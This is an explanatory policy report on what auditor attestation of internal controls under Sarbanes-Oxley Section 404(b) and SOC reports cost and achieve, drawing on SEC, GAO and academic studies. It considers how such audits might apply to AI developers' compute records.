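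Sometimes, though, direct checking isn't enough, and the auditor has to test controls even to give a figures opinion. These cases matter more for AI developers. By the time the auditor visits the restaurant chain, customers have eaten the chicken, so the main evidence of how much arrived is what someone typed into a tablet. The auditor can compare that entry with the invoice, but the comparison is worth little if a manager could have changed the entry afterwards. The PCAOB says that the reliability of information that exists only in electronic form usually depends on the controls over it, and that some estimates from complex models may be impossible to check well enough by direct testing alone. A log of jobs run on AI chips is also purely electronic, and nobody can rerun last quarter to check it.

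The integrated audit also helps the auditor judge the controls, because errors in the figures are some of the best evidence about them. An auditor who never looked at the figures wouldn't have that evidence.

### Controls-only reports: SOC 1 and SOC 2

Outside Section 404, auditors often report on controls without giving an opinion on any figures. The best-known examples are System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, which follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. According to the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, these reports help users deal with the risks of outsourcing a service.

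Suppose the restaurant chain uses an outside company to run its payroll. The PCAOB treats the payroll company's relevant controls as part of the chain's own, so the chain's auditor needs evidence about them. A payroll company with 2,000 customers hires one auditor to examine its controls and write a SOC 1 report, which its customers' auditors can all use instead of each examining the controls themselves.

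A SOC 2 report instead covers the security of a provider's systems and, if the provider chooses, their availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity". Wipfli's *SOC 1 vs. SOC 2* gives the example of a data centre that offers customers a SOC 2 report so that they don't need to inspect it frequently themselves.

Both reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor considers only whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, typically six to 12 months for SOC 1 (Cloud Security Alliance, *What is SOC 1?*, 2025). The chain's auditor would want Type 2, because the PCAOB doesn't accept a report as evidence that controls work unless it includes tests of their operation.

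A Type 2 report is more informative than a Section 404 controls opinion in two ways. It covers a period, so if the payroll company's approvals lapsed in July and August, a report on the full year would have to take that into account. It also describes the auditor's tests and their results, while a Section 404 opinion gives only the conclusion and any material weakness. The two SOC columns in the comparison below draw on *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (Blanco-Best, 2022).

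| | Section 404 controls opinion | SOC 1 Type 2 | SOC 2 Type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The company's own financial reporting | Services that affect customers' financial reporting | Systems behind a service |
| Yardstick | Usually COSO | Control objectives in the provider's own description | The provider's commitments, judged against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria |
| Time | One date | A period | A period |
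| Readers | Anyone | The provider, its customers and their auditors | The provider and others who know the system well enough, including some regulators |
| Comes with a figures opinion? | Yes | No | No |

### What SOC reports leave out

A clean SOC 1 report doesn't show that the chain's wage bill is right, because the payroll company may correctly process hours that a restaurant manager typed in wrongly. Some providers' controls work only if customers do their part, such as reviewing the hours before sending them, and the chain's auditor has to check that the chain does so. If the period the report covers ends in September and the chain's year ends in December, the auditor also has to ask what has changed since September and may need to do more tests.

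The provider also decides much of what the auditor examines. Security is the only compulsory category in a SOC 2 report, according to Linford & Company's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* Processing integrity, which covers whether processing is complete, valid and accurate, is the category closest to the reliability of a figure, but it is optional. The provider can also exclude its subcontractors' controls. So a cloud company could have a clean SOC 2 report that covers neither the accuracy of its usage records nor the contractor that stores them.

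Linford & Company also describes a vendor that put together its own "SOC 2" and passed it off as real. A genuine report includes an opinion signed by an independent accounting firm.

The public usually can't see SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports because auditors restrict them to specified readers. SOC 2 reports are restricted because readers need some knowledge of the system to interpret the results. The AICPA has another format, SOC for Cybersecurity, that anyone may read. It covers an organisation's whole cybersecurity programme, and management can't leave out the parts that contractors run, but it doesn't include the detailed list of tests. This format is probably a closer precedent than SOC 2 for an AI developer that wants to publish a controls opinion and keep its records private.

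The AICPA has proposed changes to its general attestation standards at a time when companies are reporting more non-financial information (Journal of Accountancy, *Proposed attestation changes*, 2026). In October 2026 it also proposed new SOC 2 criteria, including additions on AI governance, model monitoring, data poisoning and the management of training data (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). Comments close on 15 January 2027, and the criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. Also in October, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a certification covering the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

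These additions are about whether a company runs its AI systems responsibly. None of the ones Umesh lists covers a developer's records of its compute use or of how much of its research is done by AI. For now, a developer wanting a controls-only report on those records would probably have to write its own control objectives, as providers do for SOC 1, and it could make them easy to meet.

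## What auditor attestation under Section 404(b) costs

Larger US public companies have paid auditors to test their controls since 2004, so there is plenty of evidence on the cost, but it is messy. Auditors normally send one bill for the whole integrated audit, and few companies separately track the staff time they spend on Section 404. Researchers have to ask companies for estimates, or compare companies that must comply with similar ones that don't have to. Some companies also spend money to stay outside the rule, and that spending never appears on an auditor's bill.

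### The first years and the 2007 reform

Section 404 took effect in November 2004 for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million. The SEC extended the deadline for smaller companies several times, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from Section 404(b), though not from 404(a).

Companies that had to comply faced significantly higher costs than the SEC had projected, according to a law-firm alert, *SEC Begins Small Business Cost-Benefit Study of Section 404*. SEC staff (2009) quoted one of the agency's directors, who had called the costs "unexpectedly high" in 2005. The Government Accountability Office's research review in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) includes a study by Kinney and Shepardson, which found that audit fees rose by more than 50% in the year a company came under Section 404(b) between 2004 and 2007, compared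 with about 8% at companies already under the rule.

Auditors were then following the PCAOB's Auditing Standard No. 2, adopted in 2004, which required them to give an opinion on management's assessment of the controls as well as on the controls themselves. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced it with Auditing Standard No. 5, which dropped the opinion on management's assessment and removed procedures that the board considered unnecessary. The restaurant chain's audit follows this reduced standard, which is now called AS 2201.

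### What companies told the SEC

Around the end of 2008, SEC staff surveyed finance executives to find out whether the reform had worked. They heard from 2,907 of 8,215 companies, including nearly half of those under Section 404(b). The 404(b) companies reported spending an average of $2.87 million on all Section 404 compliance in the last year before the reform and $2.33 million in the first year after it, and they expected to spend $2.03 million in the second. The share of the audit fee they attributed to controls fell 21%, from $821,000 to $652,000.

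The reform doesn't explain the whole drop in costs, because companies also get quicker with practice. To separate the two effects, the staff looked at companies with a float between $50 million and $150 million that were in their first year of compliance. Those that started before the reform spent $755,000 on average, and those that started after it spent $760,000. Auditors' fees for the work on controls fell from $228,000 to $161,000, but the later group reported more staff time. The samples were small, at 50 and 62 companies, but the reform seems to have cut first-year audit fees without clearly cutting total costs.

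The averages below are for the first year after the reform. They don't add up exactly, because not every company answered every question.

| Public float | Audit fee for controls | Staff time | Consultants and other vendors | Software, travel and other | Whole of Section 404 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $75 million | $259,000 | $318,000 | $144,000 | $41,000 | $690,000 |
| $75 million to $700 million | $281,000 | $489,000 | $167,000 | $80,000 | $1.01 million |
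| Over $700 million | $1.13 million | $2.35 million | $480,000 | $208,000 | $3.99 million |

A few very expensive cases pull these averages up. The median company in the largest group spent $1.99 million, half the average.

Staff time is the biggest item in every row, but that depends on the hourly rate. The SEC staff used $121. At the $50 other surveys used, the average company's 11,131 hours would cost about $557,000, less than its audit fee for controls. Using a later paper by Alexander and colleagues that covers roughly the same period, GAO calculated that audit fees were the largest item, at 48% of the total. So it isn't clear whether the auditor or the company's own staff cost more.

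The executives also estimated how much of each item came from the auditor's attestation rather than management's own assessment. Mid-sized companies, in the middle row, attributed about 32% of their staff time and 28% of their vendor costs to the attestation. Those shares came to about $204,000 and covered work by employees and consultants, such as finding documents and answering the auditor's questions. Adding the audit fee of about $281,000 brings the total to roughly $485,000, a little under half of everything these companies spent on Section 404.

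All of these are estimates by executives, and nobody audited them. A company that wants a lighter rule has a reason to guess high.

In 2011 the SEC staff published a second study, on companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. The cost of 404(b) had fallen since the 2007 reform, the Journal of Accountancy reported. The median company in this range spent about $510,000 a year on Section 404, including $150,000 in audit fees for 404(b). The staff still recommended against exempting these companies. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2011), the staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, partly because an auditor has to do some work on controls in any audit.

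### When a company loses its exemption

Today a company is exempt from 404(b) if its public float is below $75 million, or if its float is below $700 million and its revenue is below $100 million. A newly listed company with revenue under $1.235 billion is also exempt for up to five years. Researchers can compare what the same company pays before and after it outgrows these limits.

GAO found 539 companies that lost their exemption from Section 404(b) between 2020 and 2022, picked 102 at random, and got fee data for 98. In the year a company lost its exemption, its total audit fee rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%. The median increase was $80,000 in the year before, when some companies were already paying their auditors to review their controls in preparation, and $47,000 in the year after.

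These companies were growing, and bigger companies pay more for audits anyway, so GAO also ran a regression on the 96 companies that had revenue, controlling for revenue and year. It found that fees were 19% higher without the exemption. That is probably the better estimate, but GAO had only total audit fees, and every company in the sample changed status, so there was no group that stayed exempt to compare them with. GAO says the results don't generalise to all public companies.

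Costs for individual companies can be much higher than the median. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fee from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, some one-off.

GAO says less about internal costs, for which it relied on a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Companies with one location averaged about $700,000, and those with ten or more averaged $1.6 million.

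People disagree about whether costs are still rising. Protiviti's surveys show internal costs roughly flat from 2016 to 2023. But an audit committee member told GAO that their auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, far outpacing the company's growth. The member blamed the PCAOB's requirements. PCAOB officials replied that the standard hasn't changed since 2007 and that they have inspected auditors consistently.

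### Comparing companies on either side of $75 million

*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares companies just above and just below a cutoff. A company with a float of $76 million had to comply in 2004, while a similar company with a float of $74 million did not. If their audit fees then diverged, the rule is the likely cause.

The design fails if companies choose which side of the threshold they fall on. A company that expects high compliance costs might keep its float at $74 million, and then the two groups would differ in more than whether the rule applies to them. Iliev collected the floats of 301 companies by hand and used each company's 2002 float to predict its 2004 float, because companies couldn't have adjusted their 2002 floats in response to a threshold that didn't yet apply to Section 404.

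Iliev found that Section 404 raised audit fees by 98%. For a company just above the threshold, which typically paid about $135,000 before the act, that is an increase of roughly $132,000 a year. The rule also lowered the market value of small companies on balance, so investors seem to have expected its costs to these companies to exceed its benefits. Companies below the threshold were exempt from both 404(a) and 404(b) at the time, so these estimates measure the effect of Section 404 as a whole, not of 404(b) alone.

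The dollar amounts behind the 98% and GAO's 13% are much closer than the percentages. GAO's companies were probably already paying about $1.7 million for their audits, so an extra $219,000 was a small percentage increase. Prices also rose a good deal between 2004 and 2022.

McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues extended the comparison to 2015, using companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million. They report on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that complying companies paid 50% more in audit fees than exempt ones over the whole period. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about its early level from 2011. They link this to regulators, who had become worried that companies were giving less attention to their controls and from 2010 examined more closely how auditors tested them. If they are right, the cost of a controls audit depends heavily on how strictly auditors are inspected,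 as well as on the text of the standard.

They also tried to measure internal costs, using selling, general and administrative expenses, which cover most of a company's overhead. Complying companies spent 25% more. The gap probably also reflects other differences between the companies, because 25% is too large to be a believable estimate of compliance costs alone. For a company with $10 million of overhead, it would mean an extra $2.5 million a year, more than twice what mid-sized companies told the SEC they spent on all of Section 404.

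### Staying small to avoid the rule

If a rule that applies to companies with a public float of $75 million or more is expensive, an unusually large number of companies should have floats just below $75 million. Economists call this bunching, and its size is evidence of how much companies would pay to avoid the rule. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) looked for bunching at floats of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, which trigger different sets of disclosure and governance rules. They found it at all three thresholds in the years when the rules applied, and at none of them in the years when the rules didn't.

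Companies mostly kept their float down by replacing equity with debt. They paid more out to shareholders, and they released more bad news in the second quarter, which the SEC uses to measure float. Their investment and operations didn't change.

Too much debt costs a company money, and the authors use that cost to infer the cost of the rule. Let *z* be the float a company would choose if there were no threshold, and *e* the float it actually has. In simplified form, the yearly cost of the extra debt is:

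Cost = *c* × (*z* − *e*)² ÷ *z*

Here *c* is a constant that depends mainly on borrowing costs and taxes. The authors estimated that the largest company willing to squeeze itself under the $75 million line would otherwise have had a float of $94.5 million. That company must be roughly indifferent between squeezing and complying, so its cost of squeezing equals the cost of the rule, which comes to $122,000 a year. This implies a *c* of about 0.03. Using the same *c* for other companies gives:

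| Float without the threshold | Yearly cost of getting down to $75 million | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | About $9,500 | Stay below the line |
| $94.5 million | $122,000 | Either |
| $120 million | About $512,000 | Comply |

The $122,000 figure covers both Section 404 and an earlier filing deadline that applies from the same public float. It is net of benefits such as cheaper capital, because companies that benefit from complying have less reason to avoid it. This may explain why the figure is so far below the $510,000 median in the SEC's 2011 study, though exaggerated survey answers could also explain some of the gap.

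The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (2024), estimates the lasting cost of the rules at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. It puts the combined cost of all three sets of rules at 4.3% for the median US public company. These percentages are the present value of all future costs, not annual costs, and Section 404 accounts for only part of the 4.3%.

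Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, is more sceptical. Between 2003 and 2015 there were only 151 more observations just below $75 million than the expected 1,121, and almost all the excess came before 2010. Dharmapala estimates that companies cut their float by at most $1.2 million to stay under the line. In the simplified formula above, a cut that small would imply that avoiding the rule is worth less than $1,000 a year, which can't be right given what auditors charge. Dharmapala acknowledges that weak bunching can also mean that float is hard to control.

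A bigger puzzle is that bunching disappeared after 2010, just after Congress made the exemption permanent and, according to McCallen and colleagues, just before the extra audit fees climbed back. Ewens and colleagues estimated the cost at the $75 million threshold only for 2003 to 2007, so their figure may not describe later years well.

There is only weak evidence that Section 404 keeps companies from listing at all, as critics also claim. Ewens and colleagues calculated that without the Sarbanes-Oxley rules, the share of venture-backed companies going public each year after 2000 would have been 0.96% instead of 0.95%. The difference is small mostly because many likely candidates were small enough to be exempt. The SEC staff found no conclusive link in 2011, and Coates and Srinivasan's review, *SOX after Ten Years*, calls the evidence on lost listings unclear.

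A threshold in an AI law could also tempt developers to stay under it. New York's RAISE Act bases its threshold on revenue, which Ewens and colleagues consider much harder to manipulate than public float.

### Why small companies pay proportionally more

A large part of the cost is fixed. A company has to document its controls, and its auditor has to plan the tests, whether it has one warehouse or fifty. In the SEC survey, the total cost of Section 404 as a share of assets was:

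| Public float | First year under 404(b) | Fourth year or later |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million to $150 million | 0.79% | 0.59% |
| $150 million to $700 million | 0.61% | 0.27% |
| Over $700 million | 0.14% | 0.08% |

Some of the fixed cost arises only once, as companies document their procedures and fix the problems they find in the first year or two. Costs have more or less settled by the third year. The rest of the fixed cost recurs, which is why the smallest group of companies still pays about seven times as large a share of its assets as the largest group after four years. Ordinary audit fees burden small companies in much the same way.

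Using the SEC's 2011 data, Ewens and colleagues found that the cost of Section 404 rises by about 0.46% when a company's float rises by 1%. The increase would be zero if the cost were fixed and 1% if it were proportional to float. A company with ten times the float therefore pays a little under three times as much. If a company with a $100 million float spends $500,000, or 0.5% of its float, a company with a $1 billion float would spend about $1.4 million, or 0.14%.

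Another reason, according to GAO, is that large companies can afford better control systems, which reduce the auditor's work. The auditor may need to test more at a small company.

These costs look fairly manageable for AI developers, since the ones legislators want to cover are large. A developer at the RAISE Act's floor of $500 million in revenue would spend 0.8% of its revenue if it spent $4 million a year, the SEC survey's average for large companies. Auditing only compute records should take less work than auditing all the controls over a company's accounts. The first year would probably be expensive, though, because developers and auditors would have to work out the procedures from scratch.

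### Audit fees at stake in 2026

Accounting firms stand to lose more than $400 million in fees if the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal to exempt more companies from 404(b), according to a Financial Times report cited in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). The proposal would exempt about 1,700 more companies, so the loss would be roughly $235,000 per company. That is close to the $219,000 increase in fees at the companies GAO studied when they lost their exemption.

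The $400 million doesn't include what the companies spend on staff and consultants for 404(b). If they still spend about 73 cents on these for every dollar of 404(b) audit fees, as mid-sized companies reported to the SEC in 2008, they would save roughly another $290 million. They would still have to do their work under 404(a).

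## What auditor attestation under Section 404(b) achieves

At a company exempt from Section 404(b), management still has to assess internal controls under Section 404(a), two executives certify them, and an auditor audits the accounts. The auditor's attestation is worth its cost only if it achieves something that these checks don't.

If the restaurant chain were exempt from 404(b) in the year its supervisors stopped checking deliveries, management might not notice the lapse, or might decide it wasn't serious enough to publish. The auditor would have to understand how the chain pays its suppliers, but could set control risk at 100%, check several hundred invoices directly and never test the supervisors' approvals. The accounts would probably be right, and nobody outside the chain would learn that the process behind them had broken down. Under 404(b), the auditor has to test the approvals and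 publish the failure. That should help outsiders and may push the chain to fix the problem sooner, but it is less clear that it makes the accounts more accurate.

### Why exempt and covered companies are hard to compare

In the 2021 financial year, 5.8% of auditors' opinions on controls were adverse, compared with 23.7% of management's own reports, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. The two rates cover different groups of companies, because nearly every public company files a management report but only the larger ones need an auditor's opinion. The gap therefore doesn't show that auditors greatly improve controls or that they overlook most weaknesses. Small companies often can't afford enough accountants, and a shortage of trained accounting staff was a factor in 71.5% of the adverse management reports, compared with 48.7% of the adverse auditor opinions.

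The outcomes are also ambiguous. If a company reports more weaknesses after an auditor starts testing its controls, the controls may have got worse, or closer scrutiny may have revealed existing weaknesses. Similarly, a low number of restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, could reflect accurate accounts or a careless auditor who missed errors.

US companies started cutting their investment in 1999, according to *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2018), so simply comparing companies before and after 2002 would make the act look responsible for a decline that began three years earlier. The post instead compares companies on either side of the $75 million cutoff, as Iliev did for audit fees. Companies below the cutoff had until the end of 2007 to comply, so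 similar companies were under different rules for three years.

This kind of comparison is convincing only for companies near the cutoff. Apart from some newly listed ones, large companies have all been subject to 404(b) since 2004, so researchers have no unaudited group to compare them with. Most of the evidence below therefore comes from companies much smaller than the leading AI developers.

### Weaknesses that management misses or hides

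*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) weighs the exemption's savings against its costs. The sample contained 5,302 exempt companies, according to Free Writings (2018). Ge, Koester and McVay estimated that 9.3% of the exempt companies that called their controls effective really had ineffective ones. They estimated that an auditor's attestation would reduce this to 5.8%, so most of the false reports would remain.

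Between 2007 and 2014, the exemption from Section 404(b) saved exempt companies $388 million in audit fees. Ge and colleagues compare those savings with $719 million in lower operating performance at companies that didn't fix their hidden internal control weaknesses, and a $935 million fall in market value that was delayed because investors didn't know about the weaknesses.

Most of the $935 million is a transfer between investors rather than a loss to the economy. If a share price stays too high for two years, people who buy during that time overpay, and the people who sell to them gain the same amount. That leaves $719 million in losses against $388 million in savings, which includes only audit fees. Adding staff and consultant costs, at the 73 cents per dollar of fees that mid-sized companies reported to the SEC, would raise the savings to about $670 million, nearly closing the gap.

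The fee estimate also matters a lot. It works out at about $73,000 for each exempt company in the sample, and at $136,000 the fees alone would match the lost performance. The study's main limitation is that hidden control weaknesses can't be observed, so Ge and colleagues had to infer which companies were misreporting. Errors in that inference affect both of their loss figures.

In *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, Kinney and Shepardson (2011) were more sceptical of the need for these audits. They studied small companies from 2003 to 2008, as the act took effect in stages. The share of small companies disclosing a material weakness rose substantially when they had their first 404(b) audit. But it rose by a similar amount at small companies that had only a first management report and an ordinary audit, and those companies avoided most of the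 extra fees.

The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Exempt companies probably have more weaknesses, so a similar rise in disclosure could still leave more weaknesses undisclosed. Kinney and Shepardson counted disclosures, so their count can't show how many weaknesses went undisclosed. The two groups also first reported in different years. Companies that started in 2007 had three more years to prepare, and their auditors had learned from the larger companies.

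*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative*, a study of companies worth less than $150 million, also favours management reports. Once companies exempt from 404(b) had to start reporting on their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell by more than it did at small companies already under 404(b). This is hard to interpret because the PCAOB relaxed the auditing standard for the covered companies in the same year. The exempt companies may also have had more room to improve.

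### Controls and accounts after an auditor tests them

Publishing a weakness is useful mainly if somebody then fixes it. Cunningham's figures below suggest that many companies fix theirs, but they don't show whether the auditor is the reason. Schroeder and Shepardson (2016), in *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control System Quality?*, studied control audits under the 2004 and 2007 standards, and management assessments. They inferred the quality of controls from the quality of the accounting figures the controls produced. Controls improved when auditors worked under the demanding 2004 standard, but the gain faded under the lighter 2007 standard.

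The financial crisis began soon after the standard changed, and it could have affected companies' accounting figures regardless of their controls. Still, the result fits with the PCAOB's inspection findings. In 2013 the PCAOB disclosed that in 15% of the control audits it had inspected, the auditor hadn't done enough to support the opinion. The PCAOB tends to inspect riskier audits, so the share among all control audits was probably lower.

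A poor audit of internal controls can be worse than none. *Integration of Internal Control and Financial Statement Audits* (Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, 2019) found that small companies with integrated audits, which cover both internal controls and accounts, were more likely to publish material misstatements than small companies that had only their accounts audited.

The audit risk model shows how this could happen. Suppose the restaurant chain's auditor tests the invoice matching badly and sets control risk at 20% when it is really 50%. The auditor then checks 222 invoices, which leaves a 25% chance of missing a material error. The real audit risk is 50% × 25%, or 12.5%, well over the auditor's 5% target. An auditor who hadn't tested the controls at all would have set control risk at 100% and checked 478 invoices, and the real audit risk would have been 2.5%.

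| | Control risk assumed | Invoices checked | Real audit risk if control risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated audit, controls tested badly | 20% | 222 | About 12% |
| Ordinary audit, controls not tested | 100% | 478 | 2.5% |

Bhaskar and colleagues couldn't assign companies to a type of audit. Small companies that have to comply tend to be larger and more complicated than exempt ones, so they have more chances to make mistakes. Iliev compared companies close to the cutoff and found that those that had to comply reported less flattering earnings, which suggests the opposite.

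The newest evidence comes from an exemption the SEC granted in 2020, mostly to companies with revenue below $100 million. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised November 2024) compares reporting changes at companies below the revenue line with those at companies just above it. The newly exempt companies didn't report more material weaknesses or have more misstatements. They rarely bought a control audit voluntarily, so most apparently thought it wasn't worth the price.

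This design is better than most because the rule changed for one group and not for the other. But after the exemption, management alone decides whether to report a weakness, so the number of reported weaknesses could stay steady even if actual weaknesses rose. Misstatements can take years to come to light. These companies had also already built their controls for an auditor and may have kept using them, so a company that has never had a control audit could turn out differently.

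Some companies may benefit much less than others. In *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors*, Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee about research on "young life-cycle" companies, which invest heavily, depend on outside money and aren't yet profitable. These companies aren't necessarily small, and their average market value was $564 million in the year 404(b) took effect. The researchers compared young companies under 404(b) with mature companies under 404(b) and with young companies that were exempt. Restatements fell at the mature companies, but the researchers found no improvement in restatements or other measures of reporting quality at the young companies under 404(b).

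The young companies also spent less on research and produced fewer patents after 404(b) took effect, and those patents led to less follow-on innovation. At the hearing, the subcommittee's chair said the paper estimated a 9% to 12% drop in research intensity and a 6% drop in patent filings. Allen blames both the money spent on compliance and the centralised decisions and formal procedures that come with control audits, which are poorly suited to exploratory research.

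Like the young companies in Allen's study, leading AI developers spend heavily on research and need outside money. But patents are a rough measure of innovation, and Allen warns that estimates from the early 2000s may not carry over to companies today. Automated accounting systems, for example, prevent many small mistakes but can repeat a single error across a huge number of transactions. An audit of compute records would not affect most research decisions, although requiring researchers to label and justify every job could cause some of the same trouble.

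### Warnings before restatements and fraud

If control audits give early warning, companies that restate their accounts should often have reported weak controls beforehand. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting Under SOX 404?*, studied companies whose restatements corrected errors linked to control weaknesses. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses while the wrong figures were in use, and that share fell over time. Ribstein (2011), in *The ineffectiveness of internal controls reporting*, cited the paper as evidence against the claim that Section 404 reduces fraud enough to justify its costs.

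Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, or had a large audit firm. Large AI developers usually fit that description.

Rice and Weber's sample can't show how often warnings succeed, because it includes only companies that restated their accounts. When the restaurant chain's auditor finds $9 million of missing deliveries in January, the chain corrects its draft accounts and never has to restate. If a control catches an error earlier, there is even less record of it. The study shows that many weaknesses go unreported, but not what share of all weaknesses do.

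Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, cited later figures to the same House subcommittee as Allen. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025) takes them from a Center for Audit Quality report on restatements between 2013 and 2022. Before a serious restatement, only 8% to 26% of control reports, depending on the year, mentioned any of the accounting problems behind it. Afterwards, 50% to 60% of reports in most years disclosed a material weakness. Cunningham concludes that control reports work more like post-mortems than early warnings.

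That is a fair criticism of control reporting as a whole, but a weaker one of 404(b), because many of the reports must have come from exempt companies, where no auditor tested the controls. In GAO's sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, 56 were by exempt companies, and 73% of those cited ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the rest. Judging the auditor's contribution would require the early-warning rate for covered companies alone.

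Cunningham also cites a study by Johnstone, Li and Rupley of 733 companies that had reported material weaknesses by 2006. Of these, 59% fixed the problem within a year of reporting it, and 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later. Cunningham takes this as a sign that disclosure and good reporting have little to do with each other. The result could equally support disclosure, since most of the companies fixed the problem within a year of having to disclose it.

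The evidence on fraud is more favourable. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) identified 127 fraud cases and tested whether fraud was more likely to come to light at companies that had earlier reported material weaknesses. Such revelations were about 80% to 90% more common at those companies than at companies in general, according to the American Accounting Association (2017), which published the study. The link came entirely from weaknesses that create a general opportunity for fraud, such as the restaurant chain's directors never questioning the finance chief, and not from narrower failures.

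A reported material weakness is a real but imprecise warning of fraud. If 1% of all companies later had a fraud come to light, the rate among those with material weaknesses would be a little under 2%, so more than 98 in 100 warnings would be false alarms. Investors choosing among a hundred shares and regulators deciding whom to inspect could still use the information. The study also counts only frauds that were discovered. A company that admits to weak controls attracts attention from regulators and lawyers, who may then find a fraud that would have stayed hidden at another company.

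### What investors pay for

If investors value reliable controls, they should demand a higher return from companies that lack them. Researchers disagree about whether they do. *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies on Firm Risk and Cost of Equity* (Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, 2009) found that after a company's audited control opinion changed, the return its shareholders demanded changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. For a company raising $500 million from shareholders, one percentage point is $5 million a year, more than the average large company in the SEC's survey spent on Section 404 compliance in total.

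Ogneva, Subramanyam and Raghunandan (2007), in *Internal Control Weakness and Cost of Equity*, compared companies with and without material weaknesses in the first year of Section 404 reports. Companies with weaknesses had a slightly higher cost of equity, but the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other company characteristics and bias in analysts' forecasts.

Following the same company over time, as Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues did, removes only the differences between companies that never change, and a company that repairs its controls has often also hired a new finance chief or recovered from a bad year. Cunningham reports little evidence in general that adverse reports raise the cost of capital, but some evidence that they do for companies that report weaknesses several years running.

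Neither paper separates the value of the auditor's attestation from the value of good controls. A study of acquisitions, described in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, comes closer. A buyer may leave a newly acquired business out of its control audit for the first year. The study covered 1,803 acquisitions by 925 companies, all subject to 404(b) and audited by one of the four biggest firms. Each target would have been large enough to need its own control audit. CPA Practice Advisor (2019) reports that after the 2007 reform made control audits cheaper, buyers were less likely to leave the target out, and the share prices of those that still left it out fell by more. These buyers were also more likely to misstate their accounts in the following year.

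This suggests that investors want the audit when it is cheap enough, and it is some of the only evidence on larger companies. But the buyers chose whether to opt out, and those that expected trouble in the new business had the most reason to postpone the audit. Investors may have been reacting to the likely trouble rather than to the postponed audit.

### Two readings of the record

Cunningham told the subcommittee that a reassessment of the act, and of 404(b) in particular, was "overdue". The main argument is that controls are a means to accurate accounts, and that Congress turned them into a goal by giving the two audits equal status. Companies then design controls that are easy to audit but may not work best. At the restaurant chain, an auditor can easily test whether every held invoice has a signature, while a supervisor who phones the kitchen to ask what arrived may catch more errors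 but leaves the auditor nothing to inspect.

Cunningham's evidence from restatements is weaker. Restatements fell from a peak of 1,788 in 2006 to 479 in 2024. Cunningham presents the 10% rise between 2023 and 2024 as a sign that the act hasn't materially reduced errors, but Hood (2026) reports in *Financial restatements drop 18%* that they fell by 18% in 2025. Restatements have also fallen much more steeply than the number of public companies, which Cunningham says has dropped from about 6,500 to about 4,000 since the act. The peak came soon after auditors began testing controls, so some of those early restatements may have corrected errors that 404(b) audits uncovered.

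According to the transcript of the House Committee on Financial Services hearing *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), Harvard law professor John Coates stressed to the subcommittee that the act is a disclosure law, and that a company can publicly disagree with its auditor about which controls it needs. He read Allen's study as showing that most companies subject to 404(b) benefit from it. He said companies still make mistakes, but fraudulent misstatements are far below their level before the act. He added that many private companies comply voluntarily.

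The fall in fraud isn't good evidence for 404(b) in particular, because the same act introduced executive certification, stronger audit committees and limits on auditors' consulting for their clients. Cunningham thinks those parts worked well. Voluntary compliance is also weak evidence, because companies exempted in 2020 rarely bought the audit. Private companies that comply may be unusual in that they are preparing to sell shares or satisfying lenders.

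Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in law, accounting and finance in 2014. In Allen's summary, the results were too mixed to show whether the act's benefits exceeded its costs. Direct costs are much easier to measure than investor confidence or prevented fraud. Later research hasn't settled the question, though it has clarified parts of it. The evidence that auditors expose weaknesses management would not have reported seems fairly good. Studies of whether they make small companies' accounts more accurate have mixed results, and any improvement depends on how well the auditor does the work.

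The witnesses at the hearing agreed on more than their statements suggested. Cunningham supported studying whether management's own report could be enough, and liked the idea of auditing some companies' controls every second or third year. Coates and Allen both wanted regulators to try changes, study the results and adjust. Coates would leave this to the SEC and the PCAOB, because they can reverse a mistake faster than Congress can.

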